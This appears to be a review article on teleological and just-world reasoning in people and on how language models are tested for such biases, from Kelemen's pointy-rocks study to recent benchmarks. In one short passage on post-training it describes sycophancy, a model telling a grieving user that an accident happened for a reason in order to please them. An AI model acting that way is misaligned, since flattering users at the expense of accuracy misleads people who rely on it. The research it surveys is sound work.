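# Teleological and just-world reasoning in language models and its effect on their judgments

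## Beliefs in purpose and desert, and how models are tested for them

Teleological reasoning explains a thing or event by a purpose it serves. Just-world belief is the belief that people generally get what they deserve. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to look for them in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people now ask these programs to explain events, assign blame, estimate risks and give advice. Few experiments involve asking a model directly about purpose or desert. Most test related judgments, such as whether someone meant to do harm or whether a bad result made a decision bad.

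Suppose a tree falls on a careful driver's car and breaks her leg. One friend thinks the accident happened so that she would finally slow down and spend time with her children, which is a teleological explanation. Another recalls that she once cheated her brother out of an inheritance and thinks she deserved something like this, which is a just-world explanation. If this friend also believes that the cheating somehow made the tree fall, the belief is an example of what psychologists call immanent justice, which means treating an earlier misdeed as the cause of a misfortune with which it had no physical connection. A neighbour says that fungus had rotted the roots, the wind was strong and the driver happened to be passing. This explanation cites several causes but still appeals to chance, because it doesn't connect them to what the driver needed or deserved.

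A belief in purpose is about some good that the accident will do, while a belief in desert is about something the driver did or the kind of person she is. Someone can believe that the accident had a lesson in it and also that the driver had done nothing to deserve it. Someone who thinks the tree fell in order to punish her holds both beliefs.

### Purpose in nature and in life events

The developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen ran a standard experiment on belief in purpose in nature. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), she showed 48 American schoolchildren aged about seven to ten and 16 undergraduates pictures of prehistoric animals and of natural objects from the places where the animals lived. One question was why the rocks were so pointy. Participants chose between a physical answer (bits of stuff had piled up for a long time) and a purpose. For half of them, the purpose was to stop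 animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them, and for the other half, it was to let animals scratch an itch.

For non-living things, first-graders chose the purpose in 71% of trials, second-graders in 75%, fourth-graders in 57% and adults in 11%. Guessing would give 50%, so the fourth-graders' preference was weak, and it came entirely from purposes that served animals (69%) rather than the rock itself (44%). When asked about an animal's body part, such as a long neck, the adults chose a purpose that helped the animal in 81% of trials, so they had no general dislike of purposes. In a second study, Kelemen first gave participants a short, purely physical explanation of how clouds form and told them to think like scientists. The children still preferred purposes, and only the fourth-graders shifted at all.

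Kelemen calls this habit promiscuous teleology, meaning that young children explain everything by its purpose, while educated adults explain only artifacts and living things that way. She thinks it develops from an early skill at inferring other people's goals. A child who lacks a physical explanation for rocks treats them as though someone had made them for a use.

The adults' low figure depends considerably on how the experimenter asks. In *British and American children’s preferences for teleo-functional explanations of the natural world*, Kelemen (2003) reports that when college-educated adults wrote free answers to questions such as why thunderstorms occur, Americans gave purposes for non-living nature 23% of the time and Britons 12%. For animals, the figures were 53% and 27%. People's ratings of their own religiosity helped predict the difference. British children showed the same broad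 preference for purposes as American children, although Britain is much less religious.

People also accept more purpose-based explanations under time pressure. In *Means to an end* (2025), psychologists at Northeastern University asked students to judge nine mistaken statements about purpose in nature. Students who had to answer within two seconds accepted 5.86 of them on average, compared with 4.52 for students who had to wait ten seconds. Earlier experiments found the same effect. The psychologist Bethany Heywood, writing for ProSocial World, notes that time pressure shifts even professional physical scientists towards purpose-based explanations, though less than it shifts students. The usual interpretation is that science education teaches people to override these explanations but doesn't remove the tendency to think of them. But the students who waited still accepted about half of the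 mistaken statements, so haste explains only part of the error.

Konika Banerjee and Paul Bloom, then both at Yale, extended the question from rocks to significant life events. In *Everything Happens for a Reason* (2014), they had 80 children aged five to seven, 72 aged eight to ten and 91 adults choose between explanations of such events. In one item, which the Yale Daily News reported, a girl called Brianna loses her puppy. Participants chose whether it ran away because she had left the front door open or to teach her that looking after a pet is a big responsibility. The youngest children favoured the lesson explanation, and this preference weakened with age.

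The tendency to see purpose in life events persists in adults. Bownds (2015), in *Is there a reason for everything?*, reproduces the summary of three further studies by Banerjee and Bloom, in which non-believers saw purpose in life events, though less than believers in God did. Heywood found much the same when she interviewed religious people and atheists in Britain and the United States about important events in their lives. One participant, who had lost a job that day, described thinking that perhaps it was meant to happen, but added that in reality they did not believe in fate.

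The origin of the habit is less settled. In Banerjee and Bloom's studies, people who were better at mentalizing (working out what others think and want) believed more in fate and found more purpose in their own lives. That fits the idea that people read intentions into the world because they are used to reading them in each other. *Means to an end* tested a related link and found no correlation between students' scores on twenty stories about mistaken beliefs and their errors about purpose in nature. The link may differ between nature and life events. A competing account explains the habit through causal learning, in particular the illusion of causality, which is believing that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated in the data.

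Psychologists also disagree about what a purpose answer means. Kelemen takes "clouds are for raining" as a sign that the speaker tacitly regards clouds as designed things. In *Teleological reasoning about nature*, the Northwestern University psychologists ojalehto, Waxman and Medin propose that such statements describe relations between living things and their surroundings from one party's point of view. A person who agrees that pine trees are homes for birds may mean only that birds use them as homes. The statement would then be good ecology, because birds eat the insects that harm pines, and they also spread the seeds.

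Their case rests on two puzzles for promiscuous teleology. Infants already tell natural things from artifacts, so it would be odd for schoolchildren to confuse them. And Indigenous adults without Western schooling, who should keep making the mistake if the theory is right, often know more about local ecology than Western-educated adults do. The relational reading also makes the testable prediction that people should readily accept several purposes for the same thing, one for each creature that uses it.

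Schachner, Kelemen and colleagues later found the preference for purposes in present-day China too, which counts against the idea that it is a product of Western religion. The finding does less to settle the disagreement with ojalehto and colleagues, who expect relational thinking, and so purpose answers, to be common in East Asia. This disagreement matters for testing language models. People use the sentence "trees make oxygen so that animals can breathe" in at least two senses, and a model's agreement with it does not show which sense applies. Statements about life events are less open to a relational reading, because it is hard to find a point of view from which a puppy's escape really is for teaching Brianna a lesson.

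### Desert and the innocent victim

Among children, belief in purpose and belief in desert can be hard to separate. The British Psychological Society's *Children as young as four believe in karma* (2017) describes an experiment in which Banerjee and Bloom offered twenty children aged four to six a toy if a coin landed the right way up. The children first heard about two other children who had tried to improve their luck, one by giving stickers to needy children and one by throwing stickers in the bin. Nine of the twenty then tried something themselves, and eight of them gave stickers away. This behaviour alone is weak evidence of either belief, because adults also praise giving. In a second experiment, 40 children heard two characters disagree about whether being friendly to a new girl at school would help someone find a lost puppy. The children sided far more often with the character who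 thought it would.

The theory of just-world belief began with the observation that bystanders sometimes turn against people who suffer through no fault of their own. Lerner and Simmons (1966), in *Observer's Reaction to the "Innocent Victim"*, asked why this happens. They told female students to watch another student for signs of emotion as she learned pairs of nonsense syllables. On a screen, the students saw her receive what looked like painful electric shocks for her mistakes. The screen showed a ten-minute film of an actress, and the shocks were fake.

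The 72 students in the analysis then rated her on fifteen scales such as likable to unlikable. The groups differed in what they believed would happen next. Some expected to watch a second session of shocks. Others thought the experiment was over, or that the film was old and the victim was now fine. Another group had voted to move her to a session where she would earn money, and had heard that the vote succeeded. The students devalued her when they expected her suffering to continue and could do nothing about it. They devalued her most when she had reluctantly agreed to the shocks so that the observers could get their course credit.

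Lerner and Simmons explain this by arguing that people need to believe outcomes are deserved, since they could hardly plan or work if they thought outcomes had nothing to do with what anyone did. Innocent suffering threatens this belief, and people can protect it by deciding that the victim was less admirable than she seemed. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?*, a study of just-world belief in moral dilemmas, distinguishes two forms of this defence. Derogation means judging the victim to be a bad person, and blame means judging that her behaviour brought on the suffering. Good fortune can prompt a similar adjustment. In an earlier experiment by Lerner, observers saw one of two workers receive a reward by pure chance and persuaded themselves that this worker had performed better. In attribution research, this is called an internal attribution, because it explains the outcome by the person's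 effort or ability. The correct explanation was an external attribution, which explains an outcome by luck or the difficulty of the task.

Evidence since 1980 does not support the textbook impression that people generally derogate victims. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (Dawtry, Callan and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 results from experiments on victim derogation. Early studies, which like Lerner's staged a live and apparently real ordeal, found it consistently. Some recent ones found no effect, and a few found that people thought better of the victim. The effect was larger where the suffering was vivid and seemed real, but the vivid studies were also the older ones, and attitudes to victims may have changed since. Dawtry and colleagues therefore ran two experiments that presented the same kind of event through more or less involving media, such as a film or a written description of a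 robbery. The more involving versions produced more derogation.

Lerner attributes the weak results to the written format, which he says leaves people calm enough to answer as they think they should, and most people know that they should not speak ill of a victim. Observers of the electric shocks also did not derogate the victim when they knew they were watching a role-play. Nearly all tests of language models use written stories. Many people describe the victim kindly in that format, so a model that does the same cannot be assumed to be fairer than people.

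### Whether belief in purpose leads to blame

Kelemen told the Yale Daily News that seeing purpose everywhere may encourage unfair judgment, since people who believe there are no accidents may conclude that others suffer because they deserve to. *Means to an end* tested a version of this idea, the hypothesis that people who think in terms of purpose assume that consequences were intended and therefore blame those who do harm by accident.

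Several other habits of judgment could produce the same blame. Outcome bias is rating a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. Hindsight bias is seeing an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened, so that the person "should have seen it coming". Observers may also infer from the harm that someone was careless. Finally, people call a foreseen side effect intentional more often when it is harmful than when it is helpful. Philosophers call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect after Joshua Knobe.

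In the first study, half of the 157 students in the analysis read a text about teleology and made up their own purpose explanations, while the other half read a neutral text. All the students then judged stories in which a person's intention did not match the result. In one story, a woman puts a white powder in her friend's coffee, thinking it is sugar when it is poison or, in another version, thinking it is poison when it is sugar.

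The text had the opposite of its intended effect. Students who had read about teleology accepted 4.66 of the nine mistaken purpose statements, compared with 5.55 in the other group, apparently because the text had alerted them to the error. They also judged less by results, though only if they had time to think. These findings fit the hypothesis, but the two groups were equally good at saying what the woman had intended, and they should have differed if purpose thinking works by distorting the perception of intention. Across individuals, accepting purpose statements also did not correlate with judging by results.

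The second study, with 134 adults, dropped the text and put the purpose statements before or after the moral stories. The order made no difference. People who accepted more purpose statements found accidental harm somewhat less permissible (r = −0.25, or about 6% of the variation between people), but they were no more willing to punish it. Accepting purpose statements showed no similar correlation with views of failed attempts to harm. Blaming someone for an accident is related to just-world belief but differs from it, since it concerns the person who caused the harm and not the victim. The experiment gives little reason to expect that people who see purposes in nature will also judge others by what happens to them. There is no better reason to expect this of language models, so a test of one tendency cannot replace a test of the other.

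### When purpose or desert is the right explanation

An answer counts as biased only if a better one was available, and explanations by purpose are sometimes correct. Kettles exist for boiling water because someone made them to do that. Biology is less obvious, but Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, argues that "we have a heart in order to pump blood" can be a perfectly scientific explanation if the history behind it is right. He imagines a population of green and brown beetles in a brown habitat. Birds eat the green ones, and after some generations all the beetles are brown. It is correct to say that they are brown for the sake of concealment, because concealment is why the brown ones survived. It is incorrect to say that they turned brown because they needed to hide or because Nature wanted to protect them, though all of these explanations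 may use the words "in order to".

Teleological reasoning, which explains things by their purpose, is an error only where nothing gave the thing or event a purpose. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (2006) includes warranted purpose explanations for hearts and telephones, and a clearly unwarranted one for rain, that it exists to make plants grow. Both kinds can apply to a single case. Suppose a tree falls on a driver by accident. Its leaves were for catching light, and a gardener may have planted it for shade, but its fall had no purpose. If the driver's brother had sawn through the trunk to make it hit her, the fall would have had a purpose, and a friend who suspected one would have been right.

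*Reasons Things Happen for a Reason*, a theoretical article on teleology, argues that people often use purpose explanations rationally and thoughtfully. It also separates two attitudes, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that psychologists tend to merge. One treats a thing as an agent with beliefs and aims, and the other treats it as something built to do a job. Believing that an accident was a message involves an agent who sent it, whereas believing that rocks are pointy for scratching may involve only a vague idea of a job.

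The standard for desert distinguishes it from responsibility. People are responsible for an outcome if they brought it about in a way they answer for, and they deserve it if it is fitting that they bear or enjoy it. For example, a driver might steer around a barrier and past a sign warning of falling trees during a storm, and have her leg broken by a tree. "Because she ignored the sign" would then be a correct explanation of her injury, and giving it would not be a sign of just-world belief. She is responsible for the risk she took, but whether she deserves a broken leg is a separate moral question. Many people would say she should pay for the rescue without thinking the injury fitting.

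Although no experiment can settle that moral question, an experiment can test whether a verdict changes with details that should not affect it, such as the old quarrel over the inheritance.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that calculates, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, commonly billions of them, and run it over a vast amount of text, correcting the numbers slightly whenever the prediction is off. The result is a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people or other programs rate highly.

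A base model learns to continue the kinds of text it was trained on, which include physics textbooks, sermons, court judgments and many messages in which people console each other with the thought that everything happens for a reason. Post-training favours some of these voices over others. It can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a sycophantic model might tell a grieving user who is looking for meaning in an accident that it happened for a reason.

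### Four ways to test a model

The simplest method is a questionnaire. The experimenter gives the model statements, such as "people generally get what they deserve", and asks how far it agrees. Questionnaires are cheap to run, an experimenter can repeat them hundreds of times, and many have human scores for comparison. However, they only record which statements a model endorses, and it may respond differently in other settings. Kelemen's adult participants avoided explanations based on purpose in a quiz but gave them in free writing. A model may likewise reject "everything happens for a reason" on a rating scale and still say it to someone who has just lost a job.

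Questionnaires also make it hard to tell whose answers the experimenter has collected. If a good model is told to respond like a typical American adult, it will reproduce the biases of American adults, and the result measures its knowledge of people. Without that instruction, it may answer quite differently. The distinction is even less clear for base models, which, given a half-completed questionnaire, predict how the respondent would continue. Only answers that a model gives in its ordinary role as an assistant are good evidence of what its users will encounter.

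A vignette is a short invented case in which one detail is varied to see whether the judgment changes. An experimenter might describe the driver and the falling tree twice, mentioning only once that she cheated her brother, and ask each time how much help she should get. A model's answers vary between runs, so the experimenter has to average over many. If a difference remains, the added detail produced it. The method's great strength is that it isolates the effect of one detail, and it can reveal tendencies that a model's questionnaire answers would contradict. But the detail may be relevant to the judgment. Someone who cheats relatives might also be less careful on the road, so a model that rates her as more at fault for a collision could be drawing a reasonable inference. The falling tree is a better case than a collision because her character has no bearing on whether a tree falls.

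Models may answer both vignettes and questionnaires from memory. The pointy rocks, the poisoned coffee and the standard just-world items have been in print for years, often alongside the results and a discussion of the correct answer. A model that has seen them in training may repeat the accepted answer, or the typical human one, which would not show how it handles a new case. Experimenters can write new cases with the same structure and compare the two sets of answers. A marked difference suggests recall, but similar answers are less informative because a model can also recognise a familiar kind of puzzle in a new setting.

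Paired probability questions test forecasts. The experimenter asks in one conversation how likely it is that an operation will succeed, and in a separate one how likely it is that the same operation will fail. If the two outcomes cover every possibility, the answers should add up to 100%. The paired-probability score is the sum of the two estimates minus 100, with both in per cent:

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

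Estimates of 80 and 35 give a score of +15, so at least one of them is too high. The experimenter can learn this without knowing how the operation turns out, which makes the score useful for questions about the future. However, the experimenter can't tell from the score which estimate is wrong, and estimates of 90 and 10 score zero even if such operations usually fail. A lopsided pair is also not evidence of a belief in desert by itself. To test for that belief, the experimenter would have to change the patient's character while keeping the medical facts the same, and see whether the kinder patient gets better odds.

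Records of real use are collections of conversations that people have had with a model for their own reasons. Unlike laboratory methods, they show how often people ask why a misfortune happened, how they word the question, and how the model replies when nobody is testing it. But researchers can't control who asks or what details they give. Users who ask about fate differ from users who ask about tree roots, and the facts of the case are usually missing, so researchers often can't tell which answer would have been correct. If a user writes that her accident must have been a sign and the model agrees, it may tend to see purpose in events, or it may tend to agree with users. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to ask the model the same question again without her opinion.

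## What general tests of cognitive bias cover

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment, such as letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. Researchers test language models for many biases at once with benchmarks, which are large, fixed sets of test questions. The main lists of biases leave out seeing purpose in events, just-world belief and immanent justice. The benchmarks cover some related biases, and they show how far a model's answers depend on its size, the wording and the kind of question.

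In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff and colleagues reported that the intuitive errors of earlier GPT models had disappeared in ChatGPT. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, calls this an early sign that post-training reshapes a model's biases. Broader tests have since found many biases in later models.

### One item from start to finish

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. From a published chart of 188 biases, they chose the ones that management research mentions most often, except for a few that they could not test or that duplicated others. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias and had GPT-4o fill them in for 200 workplace scenarios, which gave 30,000 tests.

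In the example for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must set a budget for promoting a new service. In the control version, the model chooses a level from eleven options between 0% and 100%. Before that choice, the treatment version adds the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. The model answers the two versions separately, so it cannot compare them.

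The score compares how far each answer lies from a reference value:

score = k × (|a₁ − y₁| − |a₂ − y₂|) / max(|a₁ − y₁|, |a₂ − y₂|)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the control and treatment answers, y₁ and y₂ are the reference values, and k is 1 or −1 depending on the order of the options. Suppose a model chooses 40% in the control version and 60% in the treatment version. If the anchor, rounded to 90%, is the reference value for both and k is 1, the answers are 50 and 30 percentage points from it, and the score is (50 − 30) / 50 = 0.4. The model's answer has moved two-fifths of the way to the anchor. A score of zero would mean that both answers were equally far from the anchor.

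The real models averaged about 0.4 on anchoring, and Claude 3 Haiku scored highest, at 0.67. A manager might reasonably take the 87% as a hint about what is normal, so some of the measured anchoring may not be an error. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models, and Malberg and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's bias and its size or capability.

### Size, detail and reasoning

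Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, found an effect of model size. They tested 45 models on eight biases, using 220 scenarios written with psychologists and then varied automatically. In one example, a patient chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as biased, because 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive. A program identified each model's choice by matching words and tone in its free-text reply, which probably introduced some mistakes.

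Averaged over the eight biases, the share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share fell from 57% at half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 31% at 32 billion, and was also 31% at 72 billion.

Knipper and colleagues also wrote every prompt at five levels of detail. More detail usually reduced bias. For availability bias, which is judging something likely because an example comes easily to mind, the share of biased answers fell from 28% at the lowest level to 13% at the fourth. But for overattribution, which is explaining behaviour by a person's character and neglecting the circumstances, it rose from 33% at the lowest level to 48% at the third. The researchers suspect that the added context drew the models' attention to the misleading part of the story. People who ask a chatbot about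 a misfortune often describe it at length, so the rise in overattribution could matter more in practice than the usual reduction in bias.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) separated questions about beliefs from questions about preferences. The correct answer to a belief question follows from the evidence by the rules of probability. A preference question concerns what someone wants, such as whether they would rather have $500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000. Most people take the $500. But if they start with a larger sum and the same final amounts are described as losses, most gamble, which is inconsistent.

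The researchers asked such questions of models of different ages and sizes from four companies, all from 2023 and 2024, and classed each answer as rational, human-like or neither. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five right and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. On the six preference questions, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one.

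Whether models are becoming less biased therefore depends on the kind of question they are asked. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that models amplify human biases in social judgment, and do so more strongly with each generation. Results on the belief questions used by Bini and colleagues suggest that newer models are less biased.

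Many recent models can write out their reasoning before answering, but this does not reliably reduce bias either. Kraishan tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 of Malberg's items, five for each of six biases, and varied the limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) they could use for reasoning. No model became reliably less biased as the limit rose. The test was weak for GPT-5.1 because it used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero.

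Only anchoring shifted judgments in the same direction as it does in humans. The framing effect, in which a description such as "83% success" changes the judgment, had averaged about 0.4 in Malberg's models but went in the opposite direction in all seven of Kraishan's. The models may have changed, or the items may have been unusual, since there were only five per bias.

Results were more favourable in *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), where models that reasoned first were better at following the basic rules of consistent choice. One such rule is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Reasoning may help most when there is a definite rule to apply, as there was in these tests.

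### Omission bias and yes-no bias in moral advice

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. *CogBias* (2026) groups it with the preference for leaving things as they are, and says it could affect a model's healthcare recommendations.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to several models and 285 Americans. When a moral rule conflicted with the better overall result, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The models that Malberg and colleagues tested on business decisions tended to prefer change to the status quo, so this preference for inaction was not general caution.

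A second study by Cheung and colleagues found a yes-no bias in most models. Unlike people, these models leaned towards answering "no", whichever course of action "no" stood for. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Suppose a nurse asks a model with this bias whether she should report a colleague's mistake, and it answers "no". If she had asked whether she should keep quiet, it might also have answered "no", which is the opposite advice.

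The same bias could hide a model's view of whether people deserve what happens to them. A model that answers "no" to "Did she deserve the accident?" seems to reject just-world belief, but it might also answer "no" to "Was the accident undeserved?", so an experimenter has to ask both questions. *OMIT the Action* (2026) proposes a measure of omission bias that is meant to stay the same however the question is framed.

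### The closest items to purpose and desert

None of Malberg's 30 biases or Knipper's eight concerns purpose in events, just-world belief or immanent justice. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) covers nine common biases and lists hindsight and attribution biases among its omissions. The way researchers choose biases explains part of the gap. Malberg and colleagues followed management research, and Knipper and colleagues looked for biases that are common in important decisions, so neither had much reason to include beliefs about fate. The nearest items are these:

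| Bias | Benchmark | What the model judges | Difference from purpose or desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error | Malberg and colleagues | Whether character or circumstances explain a controversial act, as the person acting or as an observer | The act is a choice, and nobody has to suffer a misfortune |
| Overattribution | Knipper and colleagues | Whether an irritable job candidate is a poor fit or might have a problem that day | It concerns behaviour, with no harm to deserve |
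| Self-serving bias | Malberg and colleagues | How far internal causes explain the model's own success or failure | The model judges only itself |
| Illusion of control | Malberg and colleagues | The model's own chance of success in an activity that succeeds half the time | It concerns control over an outcome, whether or not anyone deserves it |
| Interpretation bias | Knipper and colleagues | Whether laughter in a room is good, bad or neither | The people laughing have ordinary reasons |
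| Anthropomorphism | Malberg and colleagues | Whether a statement is more credible from a human than from a machine | It measures trust in a source |

The two attribution items come closest to testing the belief that people deserve what happens to them. Someone who explains a misfortune by the victim's character may also say the victim deserved it, but neither item tests for that judgment. Anthropomorphism may be related to belief in purpose, because people who see minds in things may also see intentions in events, but the item does not test this. Malberg and colleagues also include hindsight bias and optimism, which concern how predictable or likely an outcome seems, not why it happened.

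*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) tested whether newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, could find the passages in news articles that are likely to bias a reader. None of its nine bias categories covers purpose or desert. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.22 for locating these passages, while two human annotators scored 0.50 against each other. Although the models knew the vocabulary of these biases, they often marked a sentence merely because it cited an expert or contained a negative word.

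### Direct questions in belief surveys

Statements about purpose do appear in surveys of general beliefs. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, a questionnaire of 18 statements about what the world is like. Five of the statements form a scale called Alive, including "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose". A sample of 5,171 mostly American adults averaged 3.01 out of 5 on this scale. The models averaged lower, and the gap between the models and the adults was wider than on the scales for a good, safe or enticing world.

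This is direct evidence that these models endorse purpose in events less than people do, but the scale mixes several ideas. One statement is that events seem to happen to help the respondent, and another is that the universe needs the respondent for something important. A model could reject both because it has no life for events to improve. The reported result is for the whole scale, so these two statements may account for some of the gap.

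Paraphrases of all 18 statements gave almost the same results, so the low scores did not depend on the exact wording. Context did affect scores on the Alive scale, which rose when the researchers added a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care, and after two copies of a model had talked freely for 60 messages.

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also used a multiple-choice survey that asks the model whether fortune and misfortune are ultimately deserved or balanced, fall disproportionately on the undeserving, or follow no moral pattern. The survey has no human norms, so it cannot show whether models believe more or less than people do that fortune and misfortune are deserved. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a longer version of the 18-statement questionnaire, with separate scales named Just, Meaningful and Intentional. It plots how much additional training changed Qwen3-32B's score on each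 scale, but a change in score does not show where the model started.

### Why a low average score is not enough

Models with similar average bias scores can differ widely on the bias of interest. In Knipper's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B both gave biased answers about 26% of the time overall, but on overattribution Claude's rate was 46% and Llama's was 16%. A low bias score can also result from poor performance. The smallest Llama model in Malberg's study looked surprisingly unbiased, but it failed to choose any option in a third of the tests.

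Models may also have answered some items from memory, since Bini and colleagues used classic psychology questions. Malberg's scenarios were new, but their templates follow published experiments. The whole dataset is now public, and the only safeguard against developers training on it is a request from the researchers.

A model could work out many of the answers even if it had never seen the items. For example, it can choose the better surgeon by subtracting 11 from 100. Some items have no such clear answer. Knipper and colleagues count it as biased to choose a certain 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average, though a cautious player might have good reasons for that choice. Questions of purpose and desert are often even harder because their answers can't be calculated.

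Bini and colleagues found that larger models became more rational on questions that evidence could settle and more human-like on questions it could not. If judgments about what people deserve behave like preferences, a more capable model could show more of the human tendency toward just-world reasoning while scoring better on probability questions. Researchers could test this by giving smaller and larger models the paired stories about the driver and the falling tree.

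## Seeing purpose, intention or cause where there is none

Someone who thinks a tree fell on a driver to teach her a lesson assumes that the fall had a purpose, that someone or something intended it, and that the lesson and the tree were causally connected. Researchers have tested language models on all three assumptions, though rarely with questions about misfortunes. They have studied purpose the least and cause the most.

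### Classifying things by what they are for

In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and BLOOM, an open multilingual model, to see which properties the models use to categorize things. Psychologists study this in people with transformation stories, such as one in which scientists operate on a bee until it looks like a spider. People tend to call the result a bee if it still makes honey, and a spider if it spins webs instead.

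The researchers wrote new stories about four living things, four artifacts and four non-living natural things (lightning, a cloud, the sun and soil). They asked GPT-3 questions such as "What is the purpose of a chicken?" and took its most frequent answer as the thing's purpose. For chickens, this was producing eggs. In one story, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken, but it produces no eggs and only helps decompose organic matter. The model has to call it a chicken or a worm.

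In the first experiment, changing a thing's function made GPT-3 about 80 percentage points more likely to answer that it had become something new, while changing its appearance added only 11 points. The second experiment tested material instead of function. Changing the material added 46 points, and changing the appearance added 26. The third experiment varied all three properties together, and function outweighed material by 74 points for artifacts and 59 for living things, but by only 7 for non-living natural things. The effects were much weaker in BLOOM, and many of its answers were unclear.

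The 7-point difference matters most here because promiscuous teleology is the habit of seeing purpose in things like clouds and rocks. GPT-3 gave function special weight mainly for things that do have functions.

Classifying things by function also differs from believing that nature has purposes. In these stories, a function is something the thing observably does. A meteorologist can tell clouds apart by whether they bring rain without thinking that clouds exist in order to rain. Zhang and colleagues reject the idea that GPT-3 merely used function as a clue to a thing's kind, because transformation stories are the classic test of what people regard as a thing's essence. Even if they are right, treating function as essential to being a cloud doesn't imply that clouds exist for a purpose. GPT-3 also named a purpose for lightning, but this is weak evidence too, because the question presupposed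 that lightning has one.

### A version of the pointy-rocks test for models

No published study appears to have given a language model Kelemen's questions about pointy rocks. The closest result is the low average that Lopez-Sola and colleagues reported on their mixed Alive scale. A direct test would be easy to build. One item could be about nature and another about a life event:

- The sandstone cliffs above a lake are full of small holes. Is this because salt and wind wore away the softer grains, or so that swallows would have somewhere to nest?
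- A woman misses her ferry because the battery in her alarm clock has died. On the next ferry, she meets a man who later offers her a job. Did she miss the first ferry because the battery was dead, or so that she would meet him?

Each item needs a matching version in which the purpose is real: a warden drilled the holes for the swallows, or a friend removed the battery to bring the two people together. A model that picked the physical answer in all four cases would only be avoiding answers that mention a purpose, perhaps because it had seen the standard answers to Kelemen's items. The experimenter would also have to swap the order of the answers and ask for free explanations as well as choices. To roughly imitate time pressure, the experimenter could require an immediate answer in half of the runs and reasoning first in the other half.

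On the relational reading that ojalehto and colleagues propose, "the holes are for swallows" means only that swallows use them. The test could also check for this reading with a follow-up question asking whether the cliffs would have had holes if there had never been any swallows. Anyone who answers yes did not mean that the holes exist because swallows need them.

### Gods and spirits

An accident could have a purpose if a god or spirit arranged it, so a model's answers about the supernatural are somewhat relevant to whether it sees purpose in accidents. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines how models' other answers change when researchers alter their internal activity to make them assert their own consciousness. Before any alteration, the three small assistants in the study, Llama 3 8B and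 two sizes of Gemma 2, averaged 1.20 on a 13-item questionnaire about supernatural beliefs, on a scale from 0 to 3.

On life after death, the models averaged −0.73 on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), while the human average was +0.61. Their position on God is less clear, because the paper reports 4.58 on a scale from 1 to 6, which is on the believing side, but +0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is neutral. The human average on the second scale was +0.58.

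Kim and colleagues also compared ratings from models and people of how far various things have minds. For natural things other than animals, the models averaged 2.26 out of 10 and people 2.36, so these models were no more inclined than people to see minds in nature. This bears on purpose explanations because Kelemen traces them to an early skill at reading goals into behaviour.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, asked six larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how likely spiritual explanations were for eight events in an invented village called Harrow. Each event also had a natural explanation. For example, a recurring fever could have come from conditions in the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. When nobody in the story endorsed the spiritual explanations, the models' average ratings for them were between 0 and 7 out of 100.

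Guan then introduced two villagers who forecast the river level every week. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Five of the six models rated a natural explanation 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was never more than 6 points. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, hardly used the forecasters' records for either kind of explanation. In nearly every model, if the better forecaster said that a river spirit informed him, his endorsement carried less weight for natural explanations and no more weight for spiritual ones.

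A forecaster's bad record can't lower ratings this close to zero by much, so Guan also had the models answer as lifelong residents of a village where people believe spirits exist. Ratings for the spiritual explanations then started between 26 and 63 points, and four of the five models still gave the forecaster's record more weight when judging natural causes than spiritual ones.

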